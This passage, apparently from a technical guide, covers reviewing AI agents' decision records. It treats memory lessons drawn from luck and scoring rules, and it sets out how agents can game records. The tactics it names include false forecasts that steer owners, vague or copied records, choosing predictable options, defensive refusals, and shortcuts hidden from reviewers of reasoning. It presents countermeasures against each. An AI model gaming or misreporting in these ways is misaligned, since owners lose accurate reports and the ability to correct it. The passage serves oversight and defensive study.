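Records also show what kind of mistake caused a loss. Hullman and colleagues distinguish failing to extract the relevant information from failing to choose the best action given the information extracted. An owner can put a dollar figure on each:

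- The error of belief is the extra loss from the action that would be best on the agent's stated probabilities, compared with the action that is best on the correct ones.
- The error of choice is the extra loss from what the agent did, compared with the action that would be best on its stated probabilities.

The table applies this to three agents, each facing 400 migrations with a true risk of 5%. The amounts are averages per migration.

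| Stated risk and action | Expected failures on its own figures | Expected failures in fact | Error of belief | Error of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, migrates at once | 4 | 20 | $500 | $0 |
| 5%, migrates at once | 20 | 20 | $0 | $500 |
| 1%, tests first | 2 | 2 | $500 | −$500 |

The first two agents have identical results, so the owner can tell them apart only by their records. The third does as well as an agent with no faults, because its habit of testing happens to cancel out its error about the risk. Its failures after testing match its forecast of 0.5%, so even a calibration test would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the owner would have to compare the stated 1% with the log of earlier migrations or count the faults that the tests caught. If someone taught this agent to follow its figures, it would start skipping tests and its losses would double.

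## Learning from reviewed decisions without learning from luck

A review improves later decisions only if the agent or its owner changes something because of it. Many AI agents try to learn from their own runs by saving lessons, usually without checking whether the original decision was sound. If a sound decision fails by chance, such an agent can save a lasting rule against making it again.

### How agents save lessons

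*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of memory works. After each task, a language model reads the trace, often along with a pass or fail result, and writes a short lesson. Before later tasks, the software adds some or all of the saved lessons to the agent's input. One method, Agent Workflow Memory, saves step-by-step procedures from successful runs. Another, ReasoningBank, saves more general advice from both successes and failures.

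The model that writes the lesson has to guess what caused the result. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a single pass or fail doesn't show which of an agent's many actions mattered. They examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to a saved item that the agent had followed, most often a wrong one.

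Suppose a backup tool has succeeded in 211 of 240 runs and an alternative in 145 of 240. The better tool fails once because of a brief network fault, and the agent saves the lesson "use the other tool for backups". If later runs follow this lesson, their failure rate rises from 12% to 40%. The agent also stops using the better tool, so it gets no new evidence that the tool is reliable. Overrating the worse tool is easier to correct, because the agent keeps using that tool and sees it fail.

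Early luck can also affect a whole series of tasks. When Ye and colleagues ran the same experiments three times, adding a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of web tasks, a memory called ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points in the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points in shuffled orders. The 1.5-point gain could be due to chance.

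### An experiment with assigned luck

Nakayashiki tested whether a chance failure can influence an agent's next decision through a lesson. The experiment used 256 artificial worlds, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data, and two tools that cost the same. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The experiment then had three steps:

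1. A model read a scripted run in which an agent had used one of the tools. The experimenter had assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's instructions.
2. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and one saved note. The note could be that lesson, a lesson from the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact.
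3. The session named the tool it would call first in the next run.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. After the better tool failed by chance, they named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when the note was the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when the note was irrelevant or was a lesson from a success. Every session had the full log, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools. The effect depended on both the lesson and the reported failure, since the same lesson led to the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases when the previous run had succeeded.

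In half the worlds, the log also included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others. The smaller figure is the better measure of learning from luck, because without that statement a model could reasonably treat a recent failure as evidence that the tool was still faulty.

The models differed widely in how often they named the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The table shows each model's rates, including those with lessons written under two modified instructions.

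| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson after judging the decision | Lesson with a "no change" option | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
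| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Some of the harmful lessons were reasonable in themselves. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other tool "in the same run". The fresh session applied this advice to its first choice in the next run, and so switched from a tool that had succeeded 309 times in 365 to one that had succeeded 196 times. After a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool.

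ReasoningBank's instruction for failures may encourage lessons like Qwen's, because the writer is asked why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat. Nakayashiki tried two remedies. In the first, he asked the writer to judge the decision on what was known beforehand and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. This lowered the average to 7.5%. In the second, the writer got the same instruction after successes and failures, and was invited to say if nothing needed to change. This lowered the average to 3.1%, but it is unclear which of the two changes helped. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

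Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note, probably because the log clearly favored the other tool. Without such a log, a lucky success may do more harm. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list a user's software projects with more than 100 stars. The correct answer was "N/A". The model writing the lesson could see that answer and advised returning "N/A" if no project qualified. The agent then answered "N/A" on three related tasks that did have qualifying projects, and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version succeeded every time, but it excluded lucky successes and also hid the correct answer from the model writing the lesson, so either change could explain the improvement.

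Nakayashiki's experiment covers one lesson, read once, in an artificial choice between two tools that the models never ran. Real agents' memories hold many lessons, which could strengthen or weaken the effect, and those agents often lack a log as clear as the experiment's. The 11.6% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often agents learn from luck in practice.

### How much one failure should change

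If the backup tool itself hasn't changed, one more failure should barely affect the agent's estimate:

before: 211 / 240 = 87.9%

after: 211 / 241 = 87.6%

By this calculation, the better tool would have to fail 110 times in a row before its success rate fell below the alternative's 60.4%. A sensible agent would switch sooner, because a long run of failures suggests that the tool has broken and its old results no longer apply.

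Suppose there was a 1% chance that the tool had broken before the latest runs and now always fails. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

| Failures in a row | Chance that the tool is broken | Chance that its next run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 87% |
| 1 | 8% | 81% |
| 2 | 41% | 52% |
| 3 | 85% | 13% |

The agent should keep using the tool after one failure and switch after two, when the tool's chance of success falls below the alternative's 60%. If the initial chance of a broken tool were 10%, the agent should switch after one failure. The right response therefore depends on how often tools break, so the statement about independent failures matters in Nakayashiki's experiment. The error message matters too, since "this version is no longer supported" is much stronger evidence of a lasting change than a temporary network error.

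### When the tool really has changed

An agent that ignores every failure will miss real changes. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents several groups of interchangeable tools and changed which group was reliable without telling them. Agents often kept to old routines. A prompt to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86, where 1 means it called only reliable tools after every change. Without the prompt, GPT-5.5 already completed most tasks by calling several groups at once, so much of the gain came from fewer wasted calls. Two of the other three models improved only slightly. The same rule would harm the backup agent, which would drop its better tool after 12% of runs even if nothing had changed.

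Some changes produce no visible failure. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested agents on calendar, task and email services that changed silently. In one case, the calendar renamed its "attendees" field "guests". An agent with earlier experience still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request but saved an event with no participants, and the agent reported success. In tests with incomplete documentation, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time after a change, while agents with out-of-date experience succeeded only 23% of the time. When nothing had changed, experience raised the success rate to 100%.

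In the calendar case, an agent that saved its own verdict would record a success and strengthen the outdated lesson. Announcing the update barely helped. Having agents check the saved result helped but more than doubled the number of model calls.

These results favor lessons that state when they apply and where they came from. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat each lesson as a hypothesis with a stated condition. Before saving it, they test it on cases where it should help, cases where it might mislead, and tasks the agent already solves. They found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Lee and colleagues link each lesson to the run that produced it, so that the agent can check the evidence. Agents with the links failed 4.5% of the tasks they could usually solve without a memory, compared with 6.5% with the same lessons but no links. A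 lesson from a reviewed decision could likewise link to the decision record and include the version of the tool.

### Past decisions as examples

Some agents consult past cases instead of written lessons. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 65 borderline requests, such as refund and warranty claims, under nine written policies. Each request came with three near-copies and their recorded decisions. Changing those decisions from "deny" to "approve", but not the facts, raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in none of six attempts when the similar cases showed denials, and in all six when the same cases showed approvals.

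Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear tendency to do so. The effect on DeepSeek fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points when it was told that past decisions might be wrong and that the written policy takes precedence. When a search program picked the cases from a store, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points toward the reversed decisions.

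The cases still influenced the models when the recorded decisions were removed. For each of the six Claude and GPT models, the approval rate was 13 to 41 points lower after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, possibly because a borderline claim looks weaker next to a strong one.

The study deliberately used requests that DeepSeek found to be close calls, and near-copies of them. With near-copies of a different request, the effect on DeepSeek was only 6.3 points and could have been chance. The recorded decisions also showed approvals and denials rather than good and bad results. Still, if a company marks a sound decision as a mistake because it turned out badly, that verdict could influence the agent's next similar decision, so any verdict saved as an example should come from an outcome-blind review.

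### Holding people to account

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, where they answer for results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates argued in 1996 that outcome accountability gives people an incentive without guidance, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Much, but not all, of the laboratory research since then has favored process accountability. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgments when each clue simply added to the answer, but not when the clues interacted. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit.

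Outcome accountability did better in a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament in 2014 and 2015. The experiment had 1,850 participants and 137 questions. Researchers gave all the forecasters the same training and randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on the quality of their process, or equally on both. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the accuracy group's average forecasts scored 0.28, the mixed group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. The accuracy group's lead over the process group was larger on later questions. Differences between individual forecasters in the groups were small.

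The tournament was well suited to learning from outcomes because it used a proper scoring rule and had many questions with clear answers, so no single unlucky result counted for much. Forecasters could also learn things from the results that the official guidelines missed. On highly random tasks, by contrast, accountability generally didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse, according to *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017).

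The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of readings of that group's explanations, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. But the changes improved accuracy no more for one group's explanations than for the other's, which is a reason not to reward agents for how convincing their records sound.

It is probably best to judge an AI agent's single decisions by their process and large sets of its forecasts by their outcomes. Organizations already tend to combine the two approaches, according to the handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*.

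### What to change after each verdict

After a reviewer reaches a verdict without knowing the outcome, the owner should change only the part of the process that was at fault. The table gives a rule for each verdict, with an example from the database migration.

| Verdict | What to change | What to leave alone | Lesson to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of belief | The estimate, or how the agent gathers evidence for it | How it chooses between options | "Start from the failure rate in the log, and give a reason for any lower figure." |
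| Error of choice | How the agent uses its estimates | The estimates | "Compare expected losses, and put a price on any time saved." |
| Error of execution | The procedure or tool | The estimates and the choice | "Run exactly the script that passed the test." |
| Bad luck | The count of past results | Everything else | None |

The first three rules apply whether the decision succeeded or failed. An agent that skips a worthwhile test needs the same correction after a successful migration as after a failed one. It shouldn't learn to always test first, because a test isn't worth running when a failure would do little harm.

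An execution error can also show that the agent's beliefs were wrong. If the agent runs the wrong script in one migration out of 50, its estimates of failure should include that 2% until someone fixes the procedure.

Before recording a failure as bad luck, the owner should check whether the tool, the database or the task has changed. If any of them has, the agent's decision may still have been sound, but the old results are a poor guide to the next decision. If nothing has changed, the owner should add the failure to the log and let the agent make the same choice again.

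## How decision records are gamed and what limits it

Once an owner uses decision records to reward, retrain or replace agents, an agent can gain by improving its records without improving its decisions. It can do this by making false statements, such as giving a low estimate for an option it is trying to avoid. Gaming is hardest to prevent when the agent records only honest statements. For example, an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts can state every probability honestly and still choose the worse option because that option's result is easier to predict.

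### Deliberate gaming and habit

Gaming is deliberate if what the agent writes depends on how it expects to be checked. A habit can produce the same record without depending on who checks it. Training can create a habit if graders prefer a certain style, such as confident explanations, and the model keeps writing that way when nobody is grading. Blame can also create one if an owner replaces an agent after every visible failure, because the agents that remain will tend to be those that avoid blame, whether or not any of them was trying to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists selection pressure among the ways a forecasting model could come to influence outcomes without anyone training it to. Another is that a model learns from historical data, which its forecasts can't change, and is then used where they can affect outcomes.

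To tell whether an agent games its records out of habit or adapts them to its reviewers, an owner can change what the agent believes about the review and see whether its records change. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines a related behavior, roughly earning credit for a task without doing it as intended. Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. A crude habit wouldn't depend on these beliefs. A new form or more training may remove a habit, but an agent that adapts to its reviewers can also adapt to the new form.

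### What gaming looks like in the data

A forecast too vague to score never counts against the agent. Suppose an agent states a 5% risk of failure for each of 100 migrations, and 10 fail. If 20 of the forecasts are too vague to score, and those 20 include 6 of the failures, the owner sees 4 failures in 80 scored migrations, which matches the stated 5%. The sign of this gaming is that unscorable forecasts cluster among the riskier actions. Vagueness alone doesn't prove gaming, since the intelligence analysts Mandel and Barnes studied also wrote many forecasts too vague to score clearly.

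An agent that writes "30% risk" before every action can excuse any failure by saying it gave a warning. Over many decisions, though, failures will be much rarer than it forecast, and its estimates will hardly vary between easy and hard cases. If the true risk is 5%, stating 30% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.11. The agent's choices may also contradict its estimates. At a 30% risk, migrating at once has an expected loss of $6,000, so an agent that believed its estimate would not skip a $400 test.

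An agent can make its choice look better by comparing it with weak alternatives. For example, a record might list "migrate at once", "wait a year" and "rebuild the database by hand", but leave out testing on a copy. Across many such records, agents in similar cases will have chosen almost none of the rejected options, and the gap between the best and second-best options will be implausibly wide. A model that has only learned that a record should contain three options could produce the same pattern.

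Copied text is common in human records. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million clinical notes on nearly two million patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system repeated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020, and 45.9% of the repeated text came from a different author. Much of it may have been true, since a patient's allergies rarely change between visits, but a later reader can't tell which sentences describe something the doctor checked that day. The emergency physicians' notes that Berdahl and colleagues checked had a similar problem.

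An agent that can read its earlier records is likely to reuse their wording, and sometimes it should, because the same procedure can have the same risks. The warning sign is text that stays the same when the facts change. If the log of 40 migrations now shows 8 failures instead of 2 and the agent still records a 5% chance of failure, it has copied the number.

The last form affects the decision itself, because the agent picks the option that would be easiest to defend if it failed. Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration for a 2019 paper. They counted a decision as defensive if the manager chose an option that offered more personal protection over the one that seemed best for the organization. About 80% of the managers said at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, and such decisions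 made up about a quarter of the total.

Doctors report the same thing. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they practiced defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used imaging that wasn't clinically necessary. Both surveys rely on people's accounts of their own motives, and doctors who resent lawsuits may blame them too readily, though these are high percentages for people to admit to.

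A defensive agent would run more tests, ask people more questions and refuse more tasks than the expected losses justify. Few of its actions would fail, so an owner who reviews only failures would rarely look at its records.

### When the more valuable option scores worse

Suppose an agent can choose between two options. Option X succeeds 60% of the time and is then worth 100 to the owner. Option Y succeeds 95% of the time and is then worth 40. Failure is worth nothing in either case. The expected values are

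X: 0.60 × 100 = 60

Y: 0.95 × 40 = 38

so the agent should choose X. But the expected Brier score of an honest forecast is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success:

X: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

Y: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

A lower score is better, so an agent rewarded only for its Brier score chooses Y, which costs the owner 22 per decision on average. Its forecasts are honest and perfectly calibrated. The Brier score rewards honesty about a given event, but the agent can still improve its score by choosing which event it has to forecast.

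Blaming the agent for failures pushes it the same way. Over 100 decisions, choosing X brings in 6,000 and fails 40 times, while choosing Y brings in 3,800 and fails 5 times. If the owner investigates every failure, choosing X leads to eight times as many investigations.

An option certain to fail would have an expected Brier score of 0, better than either X or Y. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives a general version of this problem, in which the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. The paper uses a form of the Brier score in which higher is better. With ten possible outcomes, an honest forecast scores 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

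If the record includes X with its true figures, a reviewer can see from the agent's own numbers that it chose Y even though X was worth more. An agent under pressure from both the reviewer and the score therefore has a reason to omit X or understate its value.

### When the forecast decides the action

In some systems, the agent only supplies the forecasts, and the owner or a program picks the option with the highest expected value. The agent can then steer the choice by giving a false forecast. If it gives X a 30% chance of success, X appears to be worth 30, and the owner picks Y, which is worth 38. Any forecast for X below 38% would have the same effect. The owner never tries X, so the false forecast isn't discovered.

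Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analyzed this problem in 2010. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij adapt one of their examples in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). A decision maker chooses whichever of two actions has the higher forecast. The first action succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%.

| | Forecast for the first action | Forecast for the second | Action taken | Expected Brier score |
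|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | First | 0.25 |
| Steering | 20% | 25% | Second | 0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by understating the first action's chance of success, but this halves the decision maker's chance of success. The forecast for the action taken is exactly right, so a calibration test would not detect the understatement.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always follows the forecasts, no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every option. The score can depend only on what happens after the chosen action, so a forecast about any other action affects the score only by influencing which action is chosen. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this kind of manipulation "costless".

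A second forecaster doesn't necessarily help. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. Forecasters take turns revising a shared prediction, and each earns a reward for improving the forecast for the investment the company makes. The current prediction gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3.

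If this forecaster is honest, the company invests in wind and the forecaster earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the forecaster falsely says that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the forecaster earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. An owner who rewards a second model for correcting the acting agent's forecasts would create the same incentive to lie.

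The problem can be worse if the owner chooses between actions in an unusual way. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee an honest forecast even for the action taken, unless the owner restricts how forecasts affect the choice. For example, if the owner took the less predictable action whenever the forecasts were accurate, the forecaster would score better by giving inaccurate forecasts for both actions.

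One precaution is to ask for a separate forecast for each option. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Covid-19. A government that sees a forecast of many cases may introduce social distancing, which prevents those cases and makes the forecast wrong. In an extreme version, no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly predict the number of cases with distancing and the number without it, provided the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision. A decision record that gives a probability for each option already contains these separate forecasts. Asking for them makes a correct forecast possible but doesn't reward the agent for giving one.

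### Rewards that include the value of the result

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe a rule that doesn't favor predictable options. The forecaster states an expected value r for the chosen option. If the result is worth v, the score is

2 × r × v − r²

Let m be the true expected value. The expected score is then

2 × r × m − r² = m² − (r − m)²

The first term increases with the option's value, and the second penalizes misstating that value. An honest agent expects 60² = 3,600 for X and 38² = 1,444 for Y, so it prefers X. If it said X was worth 90, it would expect only 2,700.

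The owner must be able to measure the result's value, and expected values can't be negative, because −70 squared is larger than 60 squared. The owner can avoid negative values by measuring every result relative to the worst possible one.

Under this rule, the agent earns the same expected score whether it writes that X has a 60% chance of being worth 100 or that X is certain to be worth 60, so the rule doesn't reward it for recording honest probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limitation applies to every scoring rule that always makes an expert recommend the best action. Beyond the recommendation, such a rule can strictly reward only an honest statement of that action's expected value. If it also rewarded honest probabilities for particular outcomes, the expert would start to favor actions with predictable outcomes. They show that every suitable rule amounts to giving or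 selling the expert shares in the result.

Boeken and colleagues get around this by assuming the owner knows that the options' expected values always differ by at least a certain amount. The reward can then be the value of the result plus a small bonus for an accurate forecast. The bonus encourages an honest probability for the chosen option but is too small to change the choice. The table applies different rewards to X and Y, measuring accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score.

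| Reward | X | Y | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.0475 | Y |
| Chen and Kash's rule | 3,600 | 1,444 | X |
| Value + 20 × accuracy | 75.2 | 57.1 | X |
| Value + 200 × accuracy | 212 | 228.5 | Y |

The agent switches to Y when the weight on accuracy exceeds about 114. An owner will seldom know the gap between the options in advance, but can still limit the loss when the agent chooses for itself by keeping the weight low. Honest forecasts have expected Brier scores between 0 and 0.25, so with a weight of 20, the agent gains at most 5 from choosing a more predictable option and never gives up more than 5 in expected value to do so.

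If the owner has several comparable results, another method is to remove the part of the score that comes from unpredictability. Suppose an agent gives X a 60% chance in ten similar decisions, and seven succeed. The squared gap between 60% and 70% is 0.01. Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of what chance alone adds to that gap:

0.01 − (0.7 × 0.3) / 9 = −0.013

The result is negative because the gap is smaller than chance usually produces. Over many such groups, an honest agent averages zero whether it chooses X or Y, so it has no reason to prefer the more predictable option. The estimate needs at least two results for each action taken, so it can't be used for decisions that happen only once. The estimate also gives the agent no reason to prefer X, so the owner still has to reward value separately.

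### What random choices buy and cost

None of these methods strictly rewards honesty about the rejected options. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that an owner can create this incentive by giving every option some chance of being taken and dividing the score by the chance of the one that was, as in inverse propensity weighting. They compare it to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. Students will neglect a question that is unlikely to be graded unless it is worth more when it is.

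Suppose the owner takes the option with the higher forecast value 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. If the agent says that X succeeds 30% of the time, the owner usually takes Y. But on the rare occasions when the owner takes X, its score counts 20 times as much. The expected totals are

honest: 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875

false: 0.33 + 0.0475 = 0.3775

The false forecast makes the score worse by 0.09, and steering the owner toward Y no longer helps. Without the weighting, the agent would expect a score of 0.23 if it were honest and 0.06 if it steered the owner to Y, so lying would still give it a better score.

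If the forecasts are honest, taking Y in 5% of decisions loses the owner an average of 0.05 × 22 = 1.1 per decision. In the database example, skipping the test at random 5% of the time would cost an average of $25 per migration. Lowering the chance to 1 in 1,000 would cut that to 50 cents, but the weighted scores would become erratic, as any weighted estimate does for an option that an agent almost never takes. Hudson adds that training a model this way would take an enormous amount of data, and that people often can't commit to taking a bad enough action at random.

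An owner should therefore choose at random only among options that would be acceptable if they failed. The guarantee of honest estimates doesn't cover the options left out, which are often the dangerous ones where an honest estimate would be most useful. An owner who doesn't need the estimates can avoid this problem by asking the agent only for a recommendation, though that gives a later reviewer little to judge. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that suitable rewards can secure an honest recommendation without any randomness.

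### Competing forecasters and outside interests

Hudson shows that scoring two or more forecasters against each other removes their incentive to steer the owner toward more predictable options, without requiring the owner to choose at random. Each forecaster's score is how much better its forecast is than the others' average. Steering doesn't help a forecaster, because a more predictable option is easier for the others to forecast too.

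Suppose two agents both forecast 30% for X when their honest forecast is 60%, and the owner takes Y. Each then gets a relative score of zero. If one agent switches to 60%, and the owner goes by the more favorable forecast for each option, the owner takes X. The honest agent's expected Brier score is then 0.24 and the other's is 0.33. Lower is better, so either agent can expect to beat the other by 0.09 by switching to the honest forecast.

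Hudson's main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real models can share a mistake, as the three in Kaddour and colleagues' study usually did, and competition then gives none of them an incentive to correct it. Hudson also trained models in a toy environment, where competition improved both the forecasts and the owner's results and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

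All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a forecaster who also has a stake in the decision. A mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can give the forecaster a reason to report honestly by adding a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the hall, but only if the mayor knows how large that interest is. Otherwise, Boutilier can only derive limits on how far the forecast will differ from the forecaster's true belief and how much the mayor will lose. An agent that earns a bonus for finishing a migration tonight has a similar stake in going ahead, and its owner could offer the same bonus for a justified delay.

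A forecast can also change the probability of success after the agent has chosen an action. For example, a high forecast might make a migration more likely to succeed by persuading the owner to assign more staff to it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this by letting the true probability move part of the way toward the forecast. If it starts at 80% and moves a tenth of the way, an agent graded by the Brier score gets its best expected score by forecasting about 84%. Penalizing misreporting found by an audit moves the best-scoring forecast closer to 80%, but no penalty, however large, brings it to exactly 80%.

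Chan proposes a fixed reward with an audit penalty, so that the agent gains nothing from the outcome itself. The auditor must be able to tell how far a forecast is from the truth, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A reviewer who compares the agent's estimate with the evidence, without knowing the outcome, comes fairly close to filling the auditor's role, although the evidence may support a range of estimates.

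### Penalizing what the agent admits

An owner who finds an admission in a record, such as "I didn't test the backup", may want to penalize the agent for it, but that can teach the agent to stop writing admissions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

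In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

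In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the difference. This is only one comparison between small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasons field of a decision record probably needs the same protection. A reviewer can still give the decision a low score, but the reward shouldn't depend on whether the agent admitted a weakness.

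OpenAI has tested a way to reward admissions directly. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues published *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which works as follows:

1. The model completes a task and receives a reward for its answer in the usual way.
2. It then writes a confession, which says whether it followed each instruction and what it was unsure about.
3. A second model scores the confession only for honesty.
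4. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut costs the model nothing.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. It often confessed honestly when its answer had hidden a fault, but training improved this only modestly. The model also confesses after the work, when it can look back at what it did. The second model would have much less evidence for judging whether the reasons in a decision record were honest, because the record is written before the action.

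### Countermeasures

The proofs about scoring rules assume an agent that works out how to maximize its expected score. A model that acts largely from habit may not respond to a better rule until someone has trained it under that rule for long enough that small differences in score matter. The table therefore separates countermeasures that researchers have tried from those that rest on theory or common sense.

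| Form of gaming | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague outcomes | Hold the action until the record names a test and a date. Count unscored forecasts by agent and by level of risk. | No direct test |
| Cautious probabilities | Score many forecasts with a proper rule. Hold an action that contradicts the agent's own figures. | A forecasting tournament tested scoring on people, and Hathidara tested it on a small model. No direct test of holding actions. |
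| Weak alternatives | Have another model list the options before it reads the record. | No direct test |
| False forecasts for rejected options | Choose at random among acceptable options, or score forecasters against each other. | Proofs for both, and Hudson's toy experiment for competition |
| Copied text | Compare each record with earlier ones. Change a relevant fact, run the agent again, and see whether the record changes. | Researchers have used such changes to test stated reasons, but not copying. |
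| Choosing what is predictable or easy to defend | Reward the value of results, with a small weight on accuracy. Review successes and refusals as well as failures. | Proofs for the reward, under the assumptions above |
| Leaving out shortcuts and doubts | Don't penalize admissions. Reward honest reports separately from the task. | Google's accident and OpenAI's confessions, neither of which involved decision records |

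Holding an action until the record is complete is the easiest of these to try, but it only ensures that the fields are filled in properly. For example, a program can confirm that a record names a test and a date, but an agent could name a test that would pass even if 200 addresses were corrupted. A reviewer still has to read a sample of the tests and judge whether they would detect the harm.

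## What records cost and which decisions need one

Writing a decision record takes an agent perhaps ten seconds and costs a cent or two. Having a person review it can cost more than a thousand times as much. An owner can therefore afford far more records than reviews, and a record is worth keeping only where a review could save a good deal of money or prevent serious harm. Most of the steps an agent takes don't meet that condition.

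### A daily budget

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, in 100 tasks of 100 steps each. A record takes 1,000 tokens, the model writes 100 tokens a second, and its provider charges $15 per million tokens written. Each record costs 1.5 cents and delays the step by 10 seconds. If a reviewer earns $80 an hour and spends 15 minutes on a record, each review costs $20. Suppose the software flags 200 steps a day as risky and draws a random sample of 100 from the rest.

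| Records kept for | Records a day | Cost of writing | Total delay | Cost of reviewing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10,000 | $150 | 28 hours | $200,000 |
| Flagged steps | 200 | $3 | 33 minutes | $4,000 |
| Random sample | 100 | $1.50 | 17 minutes | $2,000 |
| Flagged steps and sample | 300 | $4.50 | 50 minutes | $6,000 |

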